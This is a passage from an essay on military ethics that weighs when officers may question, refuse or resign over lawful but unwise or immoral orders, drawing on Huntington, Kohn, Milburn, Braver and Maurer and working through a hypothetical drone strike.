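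Feaver and Kohn expect officers to carry out a President's legal decision fully and faithfully, even if he never consulted the military. Officers don't have to pretend to agree, though. Before the Senate confirms them, senior officers promise under oath to give Congress their personal opinion when it asks. Feaver and Kohn describe this as a tightrope, since an officer who answers too freely can seem to be campaigning against the policy he is supposed to carry out.

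### Hill 101 and Hill 102

Under the Army's own doctrine, a good officer should depart from the letter of some orders. *Future warfare requires 'disciplined disobedience,' Army chief says* (Lopez, 2017), an article from the Army's news service, reports an example that General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, gave in May 2017. In the example, Milley orders a young officer to seize Hill 101 and tells him the purpose is to destroy the enemy. The officer arrives and sees that the enemy is on Hill 102. Milley said the officer should take Hill 102 and shouldn't have to call back for permission.

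The doctrine behind this is *mission command*, in which orders state a purpose and leave the method to subordinates. The U.S. Army traces it to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. Moltke thought that commanders could not rely on any plan past the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so they should issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical details to the people on the spot. In the American version, each order comes with a short statement of the *commander's intent*, which describes what the operation is for and what the situation should look like when it ends. Subordinates have a duty to use their initiative to achieve that intent, which also limits what they may do on their own.

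The officer's choice, which Milley called "disciplined disobedience", is arguably a form of obedience. The order contained a task and a purpose. The task would no longer achieve the purpose, so the officer pursued the purpose, which his superior cared about more. But if Milley had known where the enemy was and wanted Hill 101 anyway, perhaps because artillery observers needed it to cover a river crossing, an officer who went to Hill 102 would be replacing the plan with his own. Mission command lets an officer correct for facts his superior didn't have. If they have the same facts and disagree about the plan, he should advise and then obey.

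Huntington expected justified departures of this kind to be rare. Milley wanted them to be normal, because he expected enemies to cut small units off from their headquarters for long periods. He complained that the Army was in practice teaching subordinates the opposite by over-specifying everything they had to do. The drone crew has a weaker claim to depart from orders than an isolated platoon does, because the crew can usually reach its commander in seconds.

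Milley promised a pat on the back to the officer who disobeys an order so as to achieve its purpose, but that officer may fail. A War College scholar quoted by Breaking Defense said "the rub" comes when an officer who is out of contact uses his initiative and suffers too many casualties. He can't say he was following the plan, and he has to hope that his superiors will judge him by what he knew at the time. If they don't, other officers will learn to follow orders even when doing so won't achieve the purpose.

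### Bad methods and bad policies

Cohn and colleagues wrote their 2019 analysis largely to counter the argument that if an officer may ignore a task that defeats its purpose, a general may ignore a war that defeats the national interest. They think the debate over military disobedience conflates three questions: whether to obey orders that would defeat the mission, orders that are immoral but not necessarily illegal, and orders that serve a policy the officer thinks is wrong.

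Cohn and colleagues accept departing from an order when following it would defeat the mission, as at Hill 101. This assumes that accomplishing the mission matters more than obeying each instruction, and that the person closest to the action may be better placed to judge what will accomplish it. Both assumptions are open to question, but professional armies generally want officers to make such judgements. Cohn and colleagues also think most people would agree that conscience must override an immoral order at some point, though they find it hard to say where that point is.

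They reject disobedience over policy. At Hill 101 the officer uses his own judgement about means, but his superior still sets the end. When elected leaders set the goal of a war, a general has no higher military purpose to appeal to. If he disobeys because he thinks the goal is wrong, he is choosing the goal himself, which he was not elected to do.

Cohn and colleagues also doubt that officers could apply such a permission consistently. Milburn, whom their article mainly criticizes, thinks officers should resist when Congress neglects its oversight of foreign policy, so that troops die only for a coherent cause. Officers would inevitably disagree about whether a cause is coherent, and they would have to distinguish a negligent Congress from one that is content with the way things are. If officers may decide which wars are worth fighting, it is hard to see why they shouldn't also decide on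 military budgets and weapons purchases, where the armed forces have interests of their own. Cohn and colleagues note that armies have launched coups to protect such interests. An officer's oath to the Constitution doesn't support Milburn's position, because the Constitution gives these decisions to elected bodies.

This seems right, but means and ends are hard to separate in the middle of the chain of command. The U.S. Army teaches that every operation serves a political purpose, so an officer who keeps asking what his orders are for will eventually reach questions of policy. The manual's practical limit is that officers should understand the intent of the commander two levels above them. That is the battalion commander for a lieutenant leading a platoon, but the President for a four-star general in charge of a region. The limit therefore works well for junior officers but not for the most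 senior ones, which is where Cohn and colleagues' worry about policy begins.

Their category of bad policy also includes orders that seem to undermine the political system, but some of those orders are also unlawful. An order to keep a defeated president in office by force would be bad policy, but a soldier should refuse it because it is unlawful.

### When the facts change and the order does not

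The law of war's rule of *proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. So an order's military value, which seems to be a question of wisdom, can affect whether the order is legal.

Suppose the commander orders the drone crew at noon to destroy the depot at 2 a.m. The depot holds several hundred artillery shells that the enemy plans to fire at a nearby base the next day. A family of four lives against its back wall, and the commander expects the strike to kill all of them. He and the unit's lawyer judge that the deaths, though terrible, are not excessive for the gain. Their judgment could change if the crew sees something new through the camera before 2 a.m.

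| What the crew sees | Expected military gain | Expected civilian deaths | Is the order lawful? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The depot is full | Destroys the shells before the attack | 4 | Yes, on the commander's assessment | Obey |
| Trucks have removed half the shells | Roughly half as much | 4 | Open to dispute | Report, advise, and obey if the commander's new judgement is reasonable |
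| The enemy has emptied and abandoned the depot | None | 4 | No | Report, and refuse if he insists |

The half-empty depot is the hardest case. The law gives no formula for weighing shells against lives, so two reasonable commanders could look at the same footage and disagree. The crew must report the trucks, because the commander's assessment assumed a full depot. If he weighs the strike again and reasonably decides to go ahead, the crew may think he is wrong, but their duty is again to advise and obey.

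The commander's order is worded as it was at noon, but the depot has since been abandoned, so there is no longer any advantage to weigh against four deaths. The building may no longer count as a military target, unless the enemy is likely to use it again. The crew could hardly claim that the illegality wasn't obvious, since they watched the last truck leave.

Legality depends on what the attackers could reasonably expect at the time. If the enemy had emptied the depot through a tunnel and nobody could have known, the strike would have been useless but lawful. If nobody lived nearby, bombing an empty depot would waste a missile but raise no question of proportionality, because a pointless order breaks this rule only if it is expected to harm civilians.

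Even if the strike is proportionate, the order can be unlawful if it breaches the duty to take precautions in attack, which Grimal and Pollard discuss in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*. The duty comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions. If the family leaves for market at six every morning and the shells will not move before eight, a strike at 2 a.m. may breach this duty even though the depot is full. The crew's advice to wait four hours would then be legal as well as tactical.

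Under mission command, the crew can follow the trucks on their own initiative, since the purpose of the order was to keep the shells from the guns. They might also want to hit the trucks instead of the depot, as Milley's officer went to Hill 102, but that strike needs a new assessment. The commander and the lawyer weighed the deaths of four people beside a depot, and the trucks may be driving through a town.

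### "Arbitrary and unreasonable" orders

An unwise order can also become unlawful even when no civilians are involved. Maurer quotes the Military Judges' Benchbook, a collection of model instructions for American courts-martial, which lists "arbitrary and unreasonable" commands among the kinds of illegal command.

"Unreasonable" has to be read narrowly, to mean that the order has no rational connection to any military purpose. If it covered every bad idea, every unwise order would be unlawful and nobody would have to advise and then obey. The courier order clearly has a military purpose, since killing an enemy courier disrupts the enemy's communications, even if following him would achieve more. An order to circle the drone over open sea all night might be unreasonable if the commander had no reason for it. But he might be testing the engine or trying to get the enemy to switch on a radar,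 and he doesn't have to tell the crew. Orders are presumed lawful, so the crew would be taking a serious risk by refusing on this ground.

Grimal and Pollard report a related rule in German practice, which requires orders to be compatible with human dignity and "of use for service". Under the German Soldiers Act, the test is whether the superior gave the order for official purposes, so a soldier can't refuse an order merely because it is useless. A German soldier could ignore an order to paint his captain's house, but would have to carry out a sincere but hopeless plan to win a battle if it was otherwise lawful.

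### Orders that waste soldiers' lives

The rule of proportionality protects civilians, so an attacker's own losses don't make an attack disproportionate. Suppose a colonel orders a captain to take a hill at noon across open ground. The captain expects thirty of his soldiers to die, but would expect to lose only three if he could wait until dark.

Whether the order is bad depends on why the colonel wants the hill at noon. If another battalion has to cross the river below it at one o'clock, thirty deaths may prevent three hundred, and the order may be wise and right. If he only wants to show the hill to a visiting general that afternoon, the order serves a private end and is unlawful under the judges' guidance. If he is too stubborn to change his timetable, the order is probably lawful, but it is unwise, and most people would also call it immoral.

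Cohn and colleagues class "unnecessarily dangerous" orders as moral cases because officers have obligations to the people they lead. But the captain's moral objection depends on his military one. The deaths are wrong because they are unnecessary, so if he has misjudged the tactics, he has probably misjudged the morality too. In the house case, the crew could agree that the strike would work perfectly and still object to killing the children. The captain therefore has a particularly strong reason to speak up first, since the colonel may have an answer that removes both his objections.

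If the colonel has no answer, the captain faces an order that is lawful, unwise and immoral, and the taught scheme gives two conflicting responses to such an order. Milburn would let an officer disobey orders that are "likely to harm the institution writ large", as quoted by Cohn and colleagues. That test would cover the captain's case, but it would also cover many orders that officers now treat as merely unwise, since any serious military mistake harms the institution.

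A complaint about bad policy can become a moral one in the same way, because soldiers die for the policy. Phil Klay, a former Marine officer quoted in War on the Rocks, asked whether service members can keep a sense of purpose when neither the public, Congress nor the President seems to take their wars seriously. Feaver partly agrees. He thought Obama still owed the troops who stayed in Afghanistan a convincing reason to go on risking their lives, but didn't make their obedience conditional on getting one.

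## Must an immoral but lawful order be obeyed?

American military law requires the drone crew to carry out the house order. Writers on military ethics disagree about whether the crew *ought* to carry it out. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because they use "immoral" and "unethical" to mean different things.

### Whose morality?

Personal morality binds everyone, while a professional ethic binds people because of the work they do. A professional ethic can allow things that would be wrong for anyone else. Joshua Braver, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, said on the podcast Wisconsin Law in Action that a lawyer may treat a witness brutally in court and an officer may kill. A professional ethic can also forbid things that are harmless when other people do them. For example, an officer shouldn't attend a campaign rally in uniform, though a plumber can attend one in her overalls.

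Professions differ over what to do when their ethic conflicts with the law. Braver quotes the American Medical Association's code, under which a doctor's ethical responsibilities should ultimately override legal duties. American lawyers, by contrast, must follow the law even if that means representing a client less zealously. Braver thinks army officers have never had a good answer to such conflicts, because their duty to obey and their professional ethic are both so demanding.

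Writers who defend disobedience usually have the professional ethic in mind, even when they write "immoral". Pauline Shanks Kaurin, a philosopher of military ethics, explicitly defines "moral" in *Professional Disobedience* (The Strategy Bridge, 2017) as the ethical norms of the military profession, and she rules out appeals to an officer's individual morality. In *Breaking Ranks* (2010), Milburn defines an immoral order as one likely to harm the nation, the military or the officer's subordinates without benefits that clearly outweigh the harm.

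Both definitions leave out much of what the drone crew would mean by the word. The crew objects to the house order because it would kill two sleeping children for too little gain. The children don't belong to any of the groups on Milburn's list, so he could count their deaths only indirectly, for instance if the deaths turned the village against American troops. The professional ethic requires soldiers to protect civilians but accepts that a proportionate attack may kill some. Officers could disagree in good faith about whether the ethic forbids this strike.

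There is a good reason not to let officers disobey lawful orders on personal moral grounds. Cohn and colleagues point out that armies don't let officers discriminate against subordinates whom they find morally offensive. If sincere conviction were enough to justify disobedience, an officer who believed that women should not fight could refuse to send them on missions. When an officer appeals to a shared standard instead, his colleagues can at least tell him that he has misread it.

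But a soldier can also have a serious moral objection that no professional norm supports. The philosophy paper *Unjust War and a Soldier's Moral Dilemma* argues that a soldier in a democracy should not fight in a war he believes to be unjust, though it accepts that he has a duty to obey the lawful orders of an elected government. Such a soldier objects to the war itself, and may have no complaint about how his superiors treat him or conduct the fighting.

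### Huntington's general

Huntington held that an officer given an immoral but lawful order owes obedience as a soldier and disobedience as a man. His example is a German general in the Second World War who thought that his government was wrong but that his profession required him to obey it. Unable to accept either course, the general joined his regiment at the front and walked into Polish machine-gun fire.

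Cohn and colleagues think that Huntington embellished the story. The general was probably Werner von Fritsch, a former commander-in-chief of the German army, who died outside Warsaw on 22 September 1939. Time's *Foreign News Front or Back* reported soon afterwards that the army had repeatedly denied he was in Poland, until an official communiqué announced that he had died in battle. According to military headquarters, he was leading a reconnaissance party. That was a strange job for so senior a general, which helps explain why people suspected that he had wanted to die, but doesn't prove it.

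Braver says American officers have often told him that Huntington's book is their Bible. He also says nobody could teach the general's solution at a service academy. Later writers have looked for a solution that doesn't involve the officer's death.

### The case for obeying

Richard Kohn, the historian who wrote with Feaver about officers' advice, thinks officers must obey every order that isn't clearly illegal, including orders they find immoral. He bases this on civilian control. Cohn and colleagues quote him as saying that "the military possesses no autonomy of any kind not derived from civilian political institutions". If that is true, even excellent moral judgement gives an officer no authority to set aside a decision that civilians were entitled to make.

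Kohn made a second argument in 2007 with General Richard Myers, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They wrote that one person's idea of what is "moral, ethical, and even professional" can differ from another's. The word "professional" extends the argument from personal morality to the professional ethic. If officers disagree about what their ethic requires, an officer who appeals to it is still following his own opinion, though the appeal sounds more respectable.

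Milburn replies that this would turn the military from a profession into a bureaucracy that executes instructions. His reply doesn't work as it stands. On Braver's account, lawyers' professional ethic requires them to follow the law when the two conflict, and nobody concludes that law isn't a profession. Officers could likewise have a demanding ethic in which obedience to lawful orders comes first.

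James Joyner, a political scientist, adds in Outside the Beltway's *Lawful But Unethical Orders* that voters, Congress, the Supreme Court and the Pentagon's civilian officials can stop a bad president, as well as officers. He admits that all these civilian checks could fail, but still doubts that anyone should want the armed forces to be the final judge of whether a president is a tyrant. He thinks a secretary of defense who believes an instruction is immoral is ethically obliged to refuse it, while a general must in the end obey it if it is lawful.

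Joyner does allow the general some discretion. He approves of how senior leaders handled President Trump in his first term, when they decided that a tweet was not an order and asked for instructions through formal channels. He says that more often than not the idea in the tweet then went away, but when Trump insisted on something lawful, the leaders did it.

Most of this argument concerns generals and presidents. The commander who wants the house destroyed may be making a decision that no elected official has heard of, so the case for obeying him has to rest more on Huntington's point that an army needs prompt obedience at every level. An occasional refusal because children would die might not do the army much damage.

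### The case for disobeying

Milburn argues that officers have moral autonomy because they have sworn to defend the Constitution, belong to a profession with a code of ethics, and have a duty under federal law to look after the welfare of the people they command. He concludes that they must sometimes use this autonomy to disobey a lawful order.

Milburn's main example is the occupation of Iraq. In May 2003 the Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led body that governed the country, disbanded the Iraqi security forces and excluded members of Saddam Hussein's party from public life. Milburn asks readers to assume that these decisions fed the insurgency and that a reasonable person could have predicted it. On those assumptions, he thinks the chain of command would have been justified in refusing, because Congress, the courts and the voters could not have acted in time.

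The argument depends mostly on its assumptions. Officers in 2003 had to decide without knowing what would happen, and people who confidently predict disaster are often wrong. Milburn accepts that officers are fallible, and this leads him to his best argument, about how to disobey. He insists that an officer must either carry out an order and take responsibility for it or refuse it wholeheartedly. He rejects "slow-rolling", in which the officer appears to comply while deliberately delaying, although some of Milburn's fellow students at the Marine Corps War College favoured it.

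To show why, Milburn imagined in 2010 that Congress would let gay people serve openly, as it soon did. In his example, one service chief obstructed the change while the others carried it out successfully. That chief would have been wrong, and nobody could have corrected him, because he had never admitted to disobeying. An officer who refuses openly gives his superiors a chance to change their minds, overrule him or punish him.

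Milburn also expects self-interest to keep refusals rare. Generals like being generals, he says, so they will choose carefully which causes to lose their careers over. But the threat of punishment discourages justified refusals as well as foolish ones, and it has least effect on officers who are certain they are right.

In 2019 he returned to the subject in *When Not to Obey Orders*, published in War on the Rocks, with examples from his own career. As a lieutenant in Mogadishu, he had his platoon give out food in a hungry district despite an order to give the local population nothing. During the evacuation of Americans from Libya, he put personnel on the ground at Tripoli airport, which his orders forbade. Later, as a task force commander in Iraq, he let his teams fire on Islamic State positions to help Kurdish allies without getting the approval his orders required from an American general.

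In most of these cases, as at Hill 102, Milburn broke an instruction to achieve what he took to be its larger purpose. The exception was in Iraq, where, as a battalion commander, he let his companies give fuel to the Iraqi police so that they could patrol. His superiors had banned this to force the broken Iraqi supply system to start working. The fuel helped the police that week but undermined the purpose of the ban. He says that in each case he either had no time to explain himself or did not expect his superiors to understand. The second reason is worrying, because an officer most needs to hear his superiors' answer when he expects them to disagree.

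Milburn's position is also less clear in the 2019 essay than in the 2010 one. He now says that challenging the executive on policy is a job for Congress, and that a military leader should give his advice and then carry out the decision, speak up or, as a last resort, resign. Yet he later says he would like to think that he would have refused to disband the Iraqi army, even though that order was almost purely a policy decision.

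Shanks Kaurin makes a more modest case by separating obedience from loyalty. Obedience means doing what a hierarchy demands, under threat of punishment. Loyalty means giving priority to the moral claims of particular people, groups or ideas, and a soldier is loyal to many at once, including comrades, commanders, the Constitution, the profession and fellow citizens. These loyalties can conflict, so a soldier may have to disobey a commander out of loyalty to something they both serve.

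Her examples don't quite match the house order. On D-Day, two junior naval officers saw every tank launched around them fail, so they made a tactical judgement to keep their own tanks aboard and carry them closer to shore. At My Lai, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson confronted American soldiers to protect Vietnamese villagers, but the killings he opposed were crimes, so he was not defying a lawful order. (Shanks Kaurin describes him as firing on the soldiers, but he only told his crew to fire if the soldiers attacked.) Shanks Kaurin shows that disobedience can be professional, but she deliberately sets aside where to draw the line.

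### What the Army teaches and what its courts punish

American soldiers get two official answers. One is in the Army's leadership doctrine: "Army forces reject and report illegal, unethical, or immoral orders or actions." Maurer quoted the sentence in a 2024 Lawfare essay, excerpted in Global Military Justice Reform's *Another must-read from Dan Maurer* (2024). In April 2026, Braver still described it as an often repeated phrase of Army doctrine.

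Maurer calls the sentence only partially true, because illegality is the only legal ground for disobeying an order. A soldier who refuses a lawful order may show moral courage, but he has no duty to refuse and no defence at trial. A drone pilot who rejected the house order as immoral, as her service's doctrine had taught her to do, could therefore go to prison.

The doctrine uses "reject" for both immoral orders and illegal ones, which soldiers must refuse, so the word can hardly mean only "argue against" when the order is immoral. A better way to reconcile the doctrine with the law is to read the doctrine as describing how a good officer behaves and the law as describing what the Army will punish. These can differ without contradiction, as when a journalist goes to jail to protect a source. An instructor who teaches the sentence to cadets should then also tell them that they may be punished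 for following it.

Other countries give conscience more legal weight. In 2003 a German major, Florian Pfaff, refused to keep working on a military software project because he feared it would support the invasion of Iraq. A lower court demoted him, but in 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court overturned the decision, holding that the constitutional guarantee of freedom of conscience protected him. The court considered whether his decision of conscience was serious and credible, without asking whether the officer corps agreed with him. German law therefore protected the kind of personal objection that most American defenders of disobedience exclude.

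### What officers think they swore

Braver became interested in the subject in the summer of 2020, when Trump was considering invoking the Insurrection Act to send troops against unrest in Washington. General Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, issued a memo reminding the forces of their oath to the Constitution. Braver reads the memo as a hint that they should disobey an order to deploy. Yet Milley didn't say the order would be illegal, and he later told Congress that a president could invoke the Act simply by shouting "insurrection" three times.

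This looks like a contradiction to a lawyer, because an order that violates the Constitution is unlawful. Braver (2026) wanted to know whether Milley had invented the idea or learned it. *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders* draws on six months of ethnographic research at a military college and interviews with people who write Army doctrine. It also uses a first-person account from an Army officer who defied an order concerning transgender service members, and analyses Trump's conflicts with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

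He identifies an influential reading of the oath that runs roughly as follows. Officers swear to uphold the Constitution and its ideals, not loyalty to the President, so the Constitution is the main source of their professional code. An order that violates the code also violates the oath, even if every court would uphold it, and the officer should reject it. On this reading, Milley was not confused, because he was appealing to constitutional *ideals*, such as an army that stays out of politics, which go further than constitutional law.

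Braver's evidence shows that the reading exists and that people who write doctrine and attend a military college take it seriously, but not how many officers share it or whether it is correct. The oath itself gives the reading little support. Swain and Pierce (2017), in *The Commission and the Oath*, treat an officer's oath and commission together as a moral commitment, and the commission directs the officer to follow the orders of the President and of other superiors acting under the law. An officer who relies on the lack of a promise of obedience in the oath overlooks the commission.

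According to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, officers and enlisted men between 1790 and 1862 did not swear today's oath to support the Constitution, but a different one that included a promise to obey the President's orders. If the duty to reject unethical orders came from the wording of today's oath, officers would have lacked it for most of the country's first century, which is hard to believe of a basic professional duty.

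Critics of this reading worry more about its effects than its history. An opinion piece in The American Mind, *Americans Should Not Tolerate an Unruly Military Elite*, accuses officers of using the Constitution to subvert the chain of command. In *They Make You Take an Oath to the Constitution*, Joyner and Bracknell (2022) value the oath but warn that officers' fidelity to it can't be expected to save American democracy from a president who violates his own oath.

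### Only if it is manifestly unethical

Braver shares some of these worries. He thinks the officers he studied are too willing to refuse orders, and he proposes a narrower rule, under which an officer should disobey an order only if it is "illegal or manifestly unethical". An order is manifestly unethical if it flagrantly violates the professional ethic and the profession as a whole would agree that it does. An officer who disobeys must also immediately tell her superiors that she has done so and why, and accept the risk of punishment.

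Braver models this threshold on the one for manifestly unlawful orders, for similar reasons. Disobedience endangers civilian control and sometimes lives, so the officer should obey in doubtful cases. The requirement of openness comes from civil disobedience. Braver cites Martin Luther King, who held that someone who breaks an unjust law should do so openly and accept the penalty, because this shows respect for law in general.

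Braver's favourite example of a manifestly unethical act is going to a political rally in uniform. Every officer knows that this is wrong, but also that there is a rule against it. If a colonel ordered a captain to break that rule, the order would contradict a higher one and so be unlawful, and the captain wouldn't need Braver's exception to refuse. The order would be lawful only if it came from someone with the power to waive the rule, such as the secretary of defense. Officers would probably still agree that the act was wrong if the rule were waived, but their certainty comes partly from the written rule.

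No such rule applied in his other example. On 1 June 2020, after police had driven protesters away from Lafayette Square beside the White House, Trump walked through it to pose for photographs, and Milley went with him in combat uniform. Braver says that everyone in the military establishment thought this was a huge mistake. Milley apologized.

This shows that officers can reach a consensus about something new, but that it may come too late. Milley was the most senior officer in the country and had served for about forty years, yet he did not see the problem while he was walking. No one has shown that he was ordered to go, but if he had been, he would have had minutes to predict what his profession would think the next day. The next chairman is in a better position because officers have since discussed the case. Braver expects the ethic to develop this way, through arguments in classrooms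 and professional journals. His rule should therefore work fairly well in situations that officers have already argued about, but badly in unexpected ones.

Officers and scholars may also agree on a norm but disagree about whether it justifies refusal. Graham Parsons, then an ethics professor at West Point, argued in the New York Times that the military's political neutrality has two purposes, to prevent coups and to stop a president from using the army as a partisan tool. He thinks officers may resist an order that threatens the second purpose, even if it isn't clearly illegal. Lawfare's *A Politically Neutral Military Is Not Always Obedient* (2025) also argues that neutrality sometimes requires resistance to lawful orders. Joyner believes in neutrality as firmly as Parsons does, but concludes that resisting a lawful order violates it by definition.

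Parsons imagines a president who has lost an election, refuses to leave and orders troops to disperse protesters. Joyner denies that protecting democracy would justify officers in refusing, but he thinks they might well find the order illegal. In that case, both would have the officers refuse. Their conclusions differ on an order to police American cities under the Insurrection Act. The President has a plausible legal case for such an order, but Parsons still thinks officers could be obliged to refuse it.

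The table applies Braver's rule to three orders, assuming that each is lawful.

| The order | Is it wrong by ordinary moral standards? | Does it violate the professional ethic? | Under Braver's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike the house where two children are asleep | The crew thinks it is seriously wrong | Officers would disagree | Obey |
| Attend a campaign rally in uniform | Barely, if at all | Yes, by wide agreement | Refuse openly |
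| Police an American city | It depends on what the troops have to do | Disputed | Obey |

The rule therefore permits an officer to refuse to stand on a stage, but requires the crew to kill the children. Braver wants to prevent the army from losing the public's trust or helping to end democracy, and a partisan army is a greater danger to both than one lawful strike. But his defence of disobeying unethical orders, the most careful one in the debate, doesn't cover the house order.

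A consensus can also be mistaken. Joyner recalls that most of the service chiefs were hostile to President Clinton over allowing gay people to serve but obeyed his lawful orders. Opponents appealed to professional expertise, arguing that the change would damage unit cohesion. If agreement among senior officers could justify refusal, the chiefs would have had some basis for defying an elected president over a prediction that later proved wrong. Braver could answer that he reserves refusal for orders that fundamentally threaten the military's legitimacy or democracy, and that a personnel policy does neither. That answer helps, but an officer angry enough about a policy may well believe that it threatens the military's legitimacy.

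Braver leaves the final judgement to the court-martial. Its members are officers who live by the same ethic as the accused, and he hopes they will acquit her if she is right about the consensus, even though she broke the law. He compares a conviction to disbarment. But the military judge may keep the defence from arguing about ethics, much as Watada's judge kept him from arguing about the war. An acquittal also sets no precedent, so the next officer given the same order would face the same risk. Braver says only that his rule makes the conflict rarer and less severe, and that nobody can resolve it.

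### A safe harbour for senior officers

Maurer would rather have Congress write the exception down. In *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (2025), which came before his draft definition of an unlawful order, he considered a general whom the President orders to use force inside the United States. The order looks lawful but seems to threaten Americans' civil rights. Refusing may mean disobeying the President and breaking military law, while obeying may mean betraying the Constitution the general swore to defend.

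Maurer doesn't think a general can rely on professional ethics to defend refusing the President's order. If he appeals to his profession's norms, the public may suspect that he is serving himself or hiding a political preference, especially if other generals disagree with him. He is also at a legal disadvantage, because the President has the Justice Department to argue for the order, while the general has defence counsel and Pentagon lawyers who rarely handle constitutional crises. And no statute gives the armed forces the job of protecting citizens from the President.

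Maurer begins with a test that another law professor, John Dehn, devised for officials considering resisting the President. The official must reasonably believe, to a moral certainty, that the order would clearly violate the Constitution or federal law, or would seriously undermine "constitutional principles of the highest order". Any measures the official takes must be necessary, do less constitutional damage than the order would, and be likely to stop it at least long enough for others to step in. A coup would fail this test. The official must also understand the full factual and legal context, so Maurer thinks only a handful of people at the top could ever meet the test.

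Maurer points out that Dehn doesn't define what counts as a principle of the highest order or explain what to do when two of them conflict. This is a large gap, because in the general's case two such principles, civilian control and the rights of citizens, always conflict.

Maurer adds a procedure to the test, which he calls a safe harbour. A senior officer who receives an apparently unlawful, unconstitutional or "oath-violative" order would first advise the President or the secretary against it. If they insisted, or refused to hear him, he would promptly report the order to the chairs and ranking members of the armed services committees in both houses of Congress. He could resign in good faith on constitutional grounds without being guilty of dereliction of duty or losing his pension. The law would give him no power to arrest or remove a civilian official, and a court-martial could still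 punish him if he acted in bad faith.

Even Kohn might accept that this has an advantage over Braver's rule. He objects to any military autonomy that doesn't come from civilian institutions, and the safe harbour would come from Congress. The general would also take the dispute to elected politicians rather than to a panel of other officers, as Braver's officer does. Some of the recipients would be ranking members, the senior members from the minority party, so a president whose party controlled Congress couldn't count on every recipient to stay quiet.

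It might still be too slow, since troops can reach a city before a committee has met. Dehn doubts that Congress can check a president in real time or would often want to. The phrase "oath-violative" also reopens the dispute about what officers swore. If it means "unconstitutional", it adds nothing, and if it includes constitutional ideals, each general will have to decide what those are.

The safe harbour would not protect the drone crew, because it covers only the most senior officers and concerns domestic threats to the Constitution.

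## What do objection and exit achieve?

A drone crew that can't accept the house order has several options before disobeying it. The table lists them from mildest to most drastic and describes how each usually works in the American forces.

| Step | What it does to the order | What it costs | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | May narrow it or clear up a misunderstanding | A little time | Anyone |
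| State the objection | May persuade the superior to change it | Some goodwill | Anyone |
| Put the objection in writing | Also leaves a record of what the superior knew | More goodwill, and a document that others can use against the writer | Anyone with enough time |
| Ask to be excused or reassigned | Passes it to someone else, if the superior agrees | Comrades' trust, perhaps a promotion | Anyone can ask |
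| Resign or retire | Leaves it for a successor | The career, and any further growth in the pension | Mainly officers who have served out their obligation |

### From a question to a letter

A question can change an order without anyone having to back down. If the crew asks whether the strike must happen tonight, the commander may realise that he can wait until the children have left for school. The crew can also ask a military lawyer. Congress has made it unlawful for Pentagon staff to interfere with the independent advice of the services' top lawyers, as Just Security's *How the Pentagon Personnel Firings Threaten Our Apolitical Military* points out, but Hegseth fired several of them anyway.

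If the answer doesn't satisfy the crew, they can say they think the strike is wrong. *Knowing When to Salute* (2008) argues that many senior officers overlook this kind of option because they believe they can only carry out a bad policy in silence or leave. General Harold Johnson, the Army's chief of staff during the Vietnam War, may have been one of them. He decided the President's policy was wasting lives and thought about resigning. But Golby (2015), in *Beyond the Resignation Debate*, cites evidence that Johnson never fully explained his reservations to the President or the secretary of defense.

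The consequences of objecting depend heavily on who hears the objection. George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff in the Second World War, often disagreed forcefully with President Roosevelt in private, according to The Bulwark's *When Conscience Conflicts With Commission*. Marshall kept his job. In 2020, Captain Brett Crozier went around his chain of command to warn senior civilians about COVID-19 aboard his aircraft carrier, and the acting secretary of the Navy fired him.

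A written objection makes it harder for the commander to claim later that nobody told him. It can also hurt the people who wrote it. If a crew writes that the market strike is illegal and then fires, the letter would help a prosecutor prove that the crew knew the strike was unlawful, and that knowledge would rule out the defence of superior orders. The risk is smaller with the house order, because the crew would be writing that a lawful strike is wrong.

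### Who can leave

A commander with a second crew in the next room can easily excuse the first, and he may not want reluctant people at the controls. But he can also refuse to excuse them, and then the crew must either fire or disobey.

Leaving the service is harder. Kohn (2009) says in *Always Salute, Never Resign* that officers below the top level who have fulfilled their service commitment may retire when they wish, for any reason. A young pilot who still owes the Air Force several years usually can't, and neither can a sensor operator in the middle of an enlistment. When Watada tried to resign rather than go to Iraq, the Army refused.

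General David Petraeus was commanding in Afghanistan in 2011 when President Obama decided to withdraw troops faster than Petraeus had recommended. Petraeus did not resign because he thought it would be selfish and grandstanding, and he added that "the troops can't quit", according to Hot Air's *I told POTUS I'd support his ultimate decision* (2012). This is a fair point about generals, but it also means that the people who would have to fire a missile mostly can't resign.

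### Clean hands and a cancelled strike

Suppose the commander does excuse the crew from the house order. Another crew replaces them at midnight, and at one o'clock the missile hits the house. The children still die, although the first crew didn't kill them.

Someone may leave to avoid taking part in an act or to stop it, and leaving is much better at achieving the first aim than the second. It can stop a strike if nobody else can carry it out in time, or if so many crews ask to be excused that the commander reconsiders. Armies work hard to prevent the first situation by training replacements. The Strategy Bridge's *Exit as Voice* (2020) tells officers who feel too valuable to resign that no institution would fail without them. That is probably true, but it also means the institution can carry out the order after they resign.

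The case for leaving to keep one's hands clean depends on who is responsible for the decision. In his primer for the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, Katz explains that traditionalists don't think senior officers share moral responsibility for what civilians decide. On that view, a general who gave honest advice has clean hands even if he obeys, so he doesn't need to leave. James Dubik, a retired lieutenant general, thinks senior officers do share responsibility. He would let them resign quietly as a last resort, mostly over grave wartime decisions that would waste lives.

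Both views concern advisers, but the drone crew would kill the children itself, so it has a stronger reason to step aside than a general has to resign over a policy. Stepping aside would also do less damage to civilian control, since hardly anyone outside the unit would hear of it.

### Kohn's objection to resignation

Kohn counts a request for retirement or reassignment as a resignation if the officer makes it over rejected advice, a policy or a moral qualm. He thinks such a resignation is a political act because it publicly disputes the judgement of elected leaders and lends the military's prestige to their opponents. Katz quotes him as saying that "even a hint or threat of resignation in protest would be improper".

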